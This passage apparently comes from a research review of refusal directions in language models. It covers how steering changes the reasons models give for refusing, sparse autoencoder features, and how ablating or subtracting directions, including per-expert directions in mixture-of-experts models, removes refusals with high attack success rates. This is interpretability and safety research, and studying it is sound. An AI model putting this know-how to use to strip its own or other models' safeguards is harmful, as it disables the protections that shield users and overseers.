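The directions change the reasons a model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the reason given in each answer. In Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported-request directions always made the model cite its limits as an AI. The direction for incomplete requests made it claim not to understand the request in 76% of cases. All seven safety directions mostly produced appeals to safety or ethics.

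The effect was weaker in Llama, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals. The categories were also too broad to distinguish the safety directions from one another in any model.

To separate the reason for refusing from the topic, Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind several directions so that each kept its subject but invited another kind of refusal, and then rebuilt the directions. The unsteered model cited limits on its abilities in 6 of 50 answers. Steering with a direction rebuilt from safety prompts, rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, raised that to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and the remaining two had no positive effect. Joad and colleagues infer that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites clearly supports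 this.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* measured the style of Gemma's responses to self-reference requests, such as questions about the system prompt, which the model already tends to refuse. Adding the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests raised the frequency of words about harm and safety from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions, and the model still refused more than 80% of the time. Adding the self-reference direction on harmful requests had a smaller effect, raising phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Each condition used only ten prompts, and the list of safety words included stock refusal phrases, so part of the increase in safety words reflects more formulaic refusals.

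Style also affects refusal counts. When the same study ablated features aligned with the self-reference direction, the refusal rate measured by a phrase-based classifier fell from 100% to 35%. A language model judge found that formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% while deflections rose from 35% to 50%, so most of the apparent loss of refusal was a change of wording.

Joad and colleagues measured refusal rates with WildGuard, a trained classifier. It matched the human annotators on 96% of the responses where the annotators agreed with each other. Many of the responses that the annotators disagreed on asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before helping. The non-safety directions produce these styles of response, so their refusal rates are probably the least certain.

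### What ablation removes

Ablating a direction may remove little refusal even if adding it reliably produces refusal. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and measured the share of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused, using a test pool drawn from all 11 categories.

| Direction ablated | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single category, lowest | 0% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
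| Single category, highest | 14.1% | 39.1% | 73.5% |
| Reported as a mixture of all categories | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

In Gemma, no single-category direction removed much refusal. In Qwen, the results varied widely, and the XSTest direction removed most refusals. The Llama figures are less reliable because the test prompts appear to be ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama may not have refused all of them to begin with.

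A simple model shows how a shared component could make the mixture so much more effective. Suppose each category's direction is $r_i = s + u_i$, where $s$ is common to all categories, $u_i$ is specific to one, and all these parts are orthogonal and equally long. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, close to the average for Gemma. Ablating one direction removes a share of the common component equal to their squared cosine:

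$$\cos^2(r_i, s) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Averaging $n$ categories keeps $s$ and shrinks the specific parts, which gives

$$\cos^2(\bar{r}, s) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 11 categories, ablating the mixture removes 92% of the common component. Ablating a single direction leaves half of it, which could be enough to keep the model refusing.

The detailed results don't fit this model well. Under it, each direction should at least remove refusal in its own category. But in Gemma, the directions for incomplete requests and professional advice removed no refusals in the pool, which should have included prompts from their own categories. Poor transfer between categories therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

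The figures reported for the mixture also overstate what mixing achieves. The 81.1% for Gemma matches the best of five runs in which the researchers also filtered the prompts before combining them. Sampling evenly across categories without that filter gave 45.8% on average. The 87.1% for Qwen matches a direction built only from WildGuardMix, a dataset of safety prompts. The same method gave 75.8% in Gemma, where the study's other WildGuardMix direction gave 1.8%. The choice of prompts therefore mattered more than the number of categories.

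The direction built only from safety prompts also reduced other kinds of refusal, which is evidence of a shared component. Ablating it removed 92% of safety refusals and 76% of non-safety refusals in Qwen, and 96% and 25% in Gemma. Even Gemma's best mixture removed only 41% of non-safety refusals. Qwen's safety and non-safety refusals thus seem to share most of what ablation removes, while many of Gemma's non-safety refusals rely on something else. This agrees with the separation Wang and colleagues found between safety and general refusals.

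### The shared core of features

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern of similar refusal rates and different styles with sparse autoencoder features. For each category they compared how often a feature $j$ was active on refused harmful prompts and on answered harmless ones:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

They then ranked the features by this difference and rebuilt each category's direction from its top-ranked features. The rebuilt directions had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

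The chosen features can reconstruct each direction well even if different directions use different features. Directions that use the same features can also be dissimilar, because their similarity depends on how much weight each direction gives to each feature. For example, if two features have orthogonal vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ of equal length, the directions $10d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + 10d_2$ contain both features but have a cosine of about 0.2.

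The evidence for shared features comes from comparing each category's top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 categories' lists, whereas random lists would have almost none in common. The paper interprets the common features as a reusable core of refusal and the rest as a tail specific to particular styles or subjects.

A list of 1,000 features is too long to identify a core, though. About 91 features are active on a typical token in the layer 20 autoencoder, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. The firing rates of all features on refused prompts therefore sum to about 91, so the positive differences $\Delta_j$ sum to at most that. Across 1,000 features, the average difference is at most 0.09, so the typical feature in a list barely distinguishes refused prompts from answered ones. If the lists also include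 features that are never active at that token, ties at zero could put the same features in every list.

The overlap also does not track how similar the directions are. At layer 20, the XSTest and incomplete-request lists share 849 features, although their directions have a cosine of −0.06. One of the general safety categories shares 789 features with the crime category, although their directions have a cosine of 0.89. The overlap may mostly reflect which features tend to be active at that token.

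The top ten features are a better guide to meaning. Some recurred across categories, including ones that a language model labelled as requests for harmful content, disinformation or prohibited material. Others appeared in only one category, such as one labelled as requests for audio transcription. But some labels changed with the prompts used. One feature looked like a detector of missing input in the combined data and of malware requests in the crime data. Such a feature could respond to something the two datasets share, or the labels could describe the prompts better than the feature.

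A direct test of whether refusal directions share a common core would ablate the common features and the category-specific ones separately. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* did something close to this with two categories, ablating the 250 features most aligned with each. Ablating the harmful-request features cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of self-reference requests at 100%. Ablating the self-reference features left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. If a common core caused most of the refusal, ablating either set should have weakened both kinds. The evaluation was small, but it suggests that category-specific features affect whether a model refuses as well as how it refuses.

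### Expert directions in mixture-of-experts models

Some models allow a comparison between a direction's cosine and its effect at a finer level. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. With $p_e$ for the router's weight on expert $e$, the layer's feed-forward output is

$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{chosen}} p_e\,\text{FFN}_e(x)$$

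Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE with three system prompts each, for nine settings in total. Subtracting a difference-in-means direction computed from the whole layer gave attack success rates of 66% to 94%. They then computed a direction from each expert's output in the same layer and searched for the direction that worked best on a small set of prompts. On average, this direction recovered 54% of the whole-layer effect.

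In each model, one or two experts had directions much closer to the whole-layer direction than the others. The search selected the closest expert in only one of the nine settings. When Marbut and colleagues used the closest expert, they recovered 60% of the effect on average, ranging from 9% to 97%. The closest expert did better than the selected one in six settings, about as well in one and worse in two.

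Cosine was therefore no worse a guide than the search, but it could not predict the size of the effect. One reason is that the intervention scales each expert's direction by the router's weight, which is not part of the cosine. The whole-layer direction also includes contributions from attention and earlier layers, which no expert's output fully contains.

The difference between 54% and 60% is too small to favour either method. In the one setting where both methods picked the same expert, its attack success rate was about 35% in one experiment and 55% in the other. Steering strength is a likely cause of this gap, because the effect was very sensitive to strength and did not rise steadily with it.

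Attack success rate also doesn't capture all the effects of the expert directions. In GPT-OSS 20B, the selected expert's direction reduced refusals to 3% of answers, compared with 9% for the whole-layer direction. But with the expert's direction, only 38% of answers addressed the request, and most of the rest were incoherent or evasive. With the whole-layer direction, 81% addressed the request.
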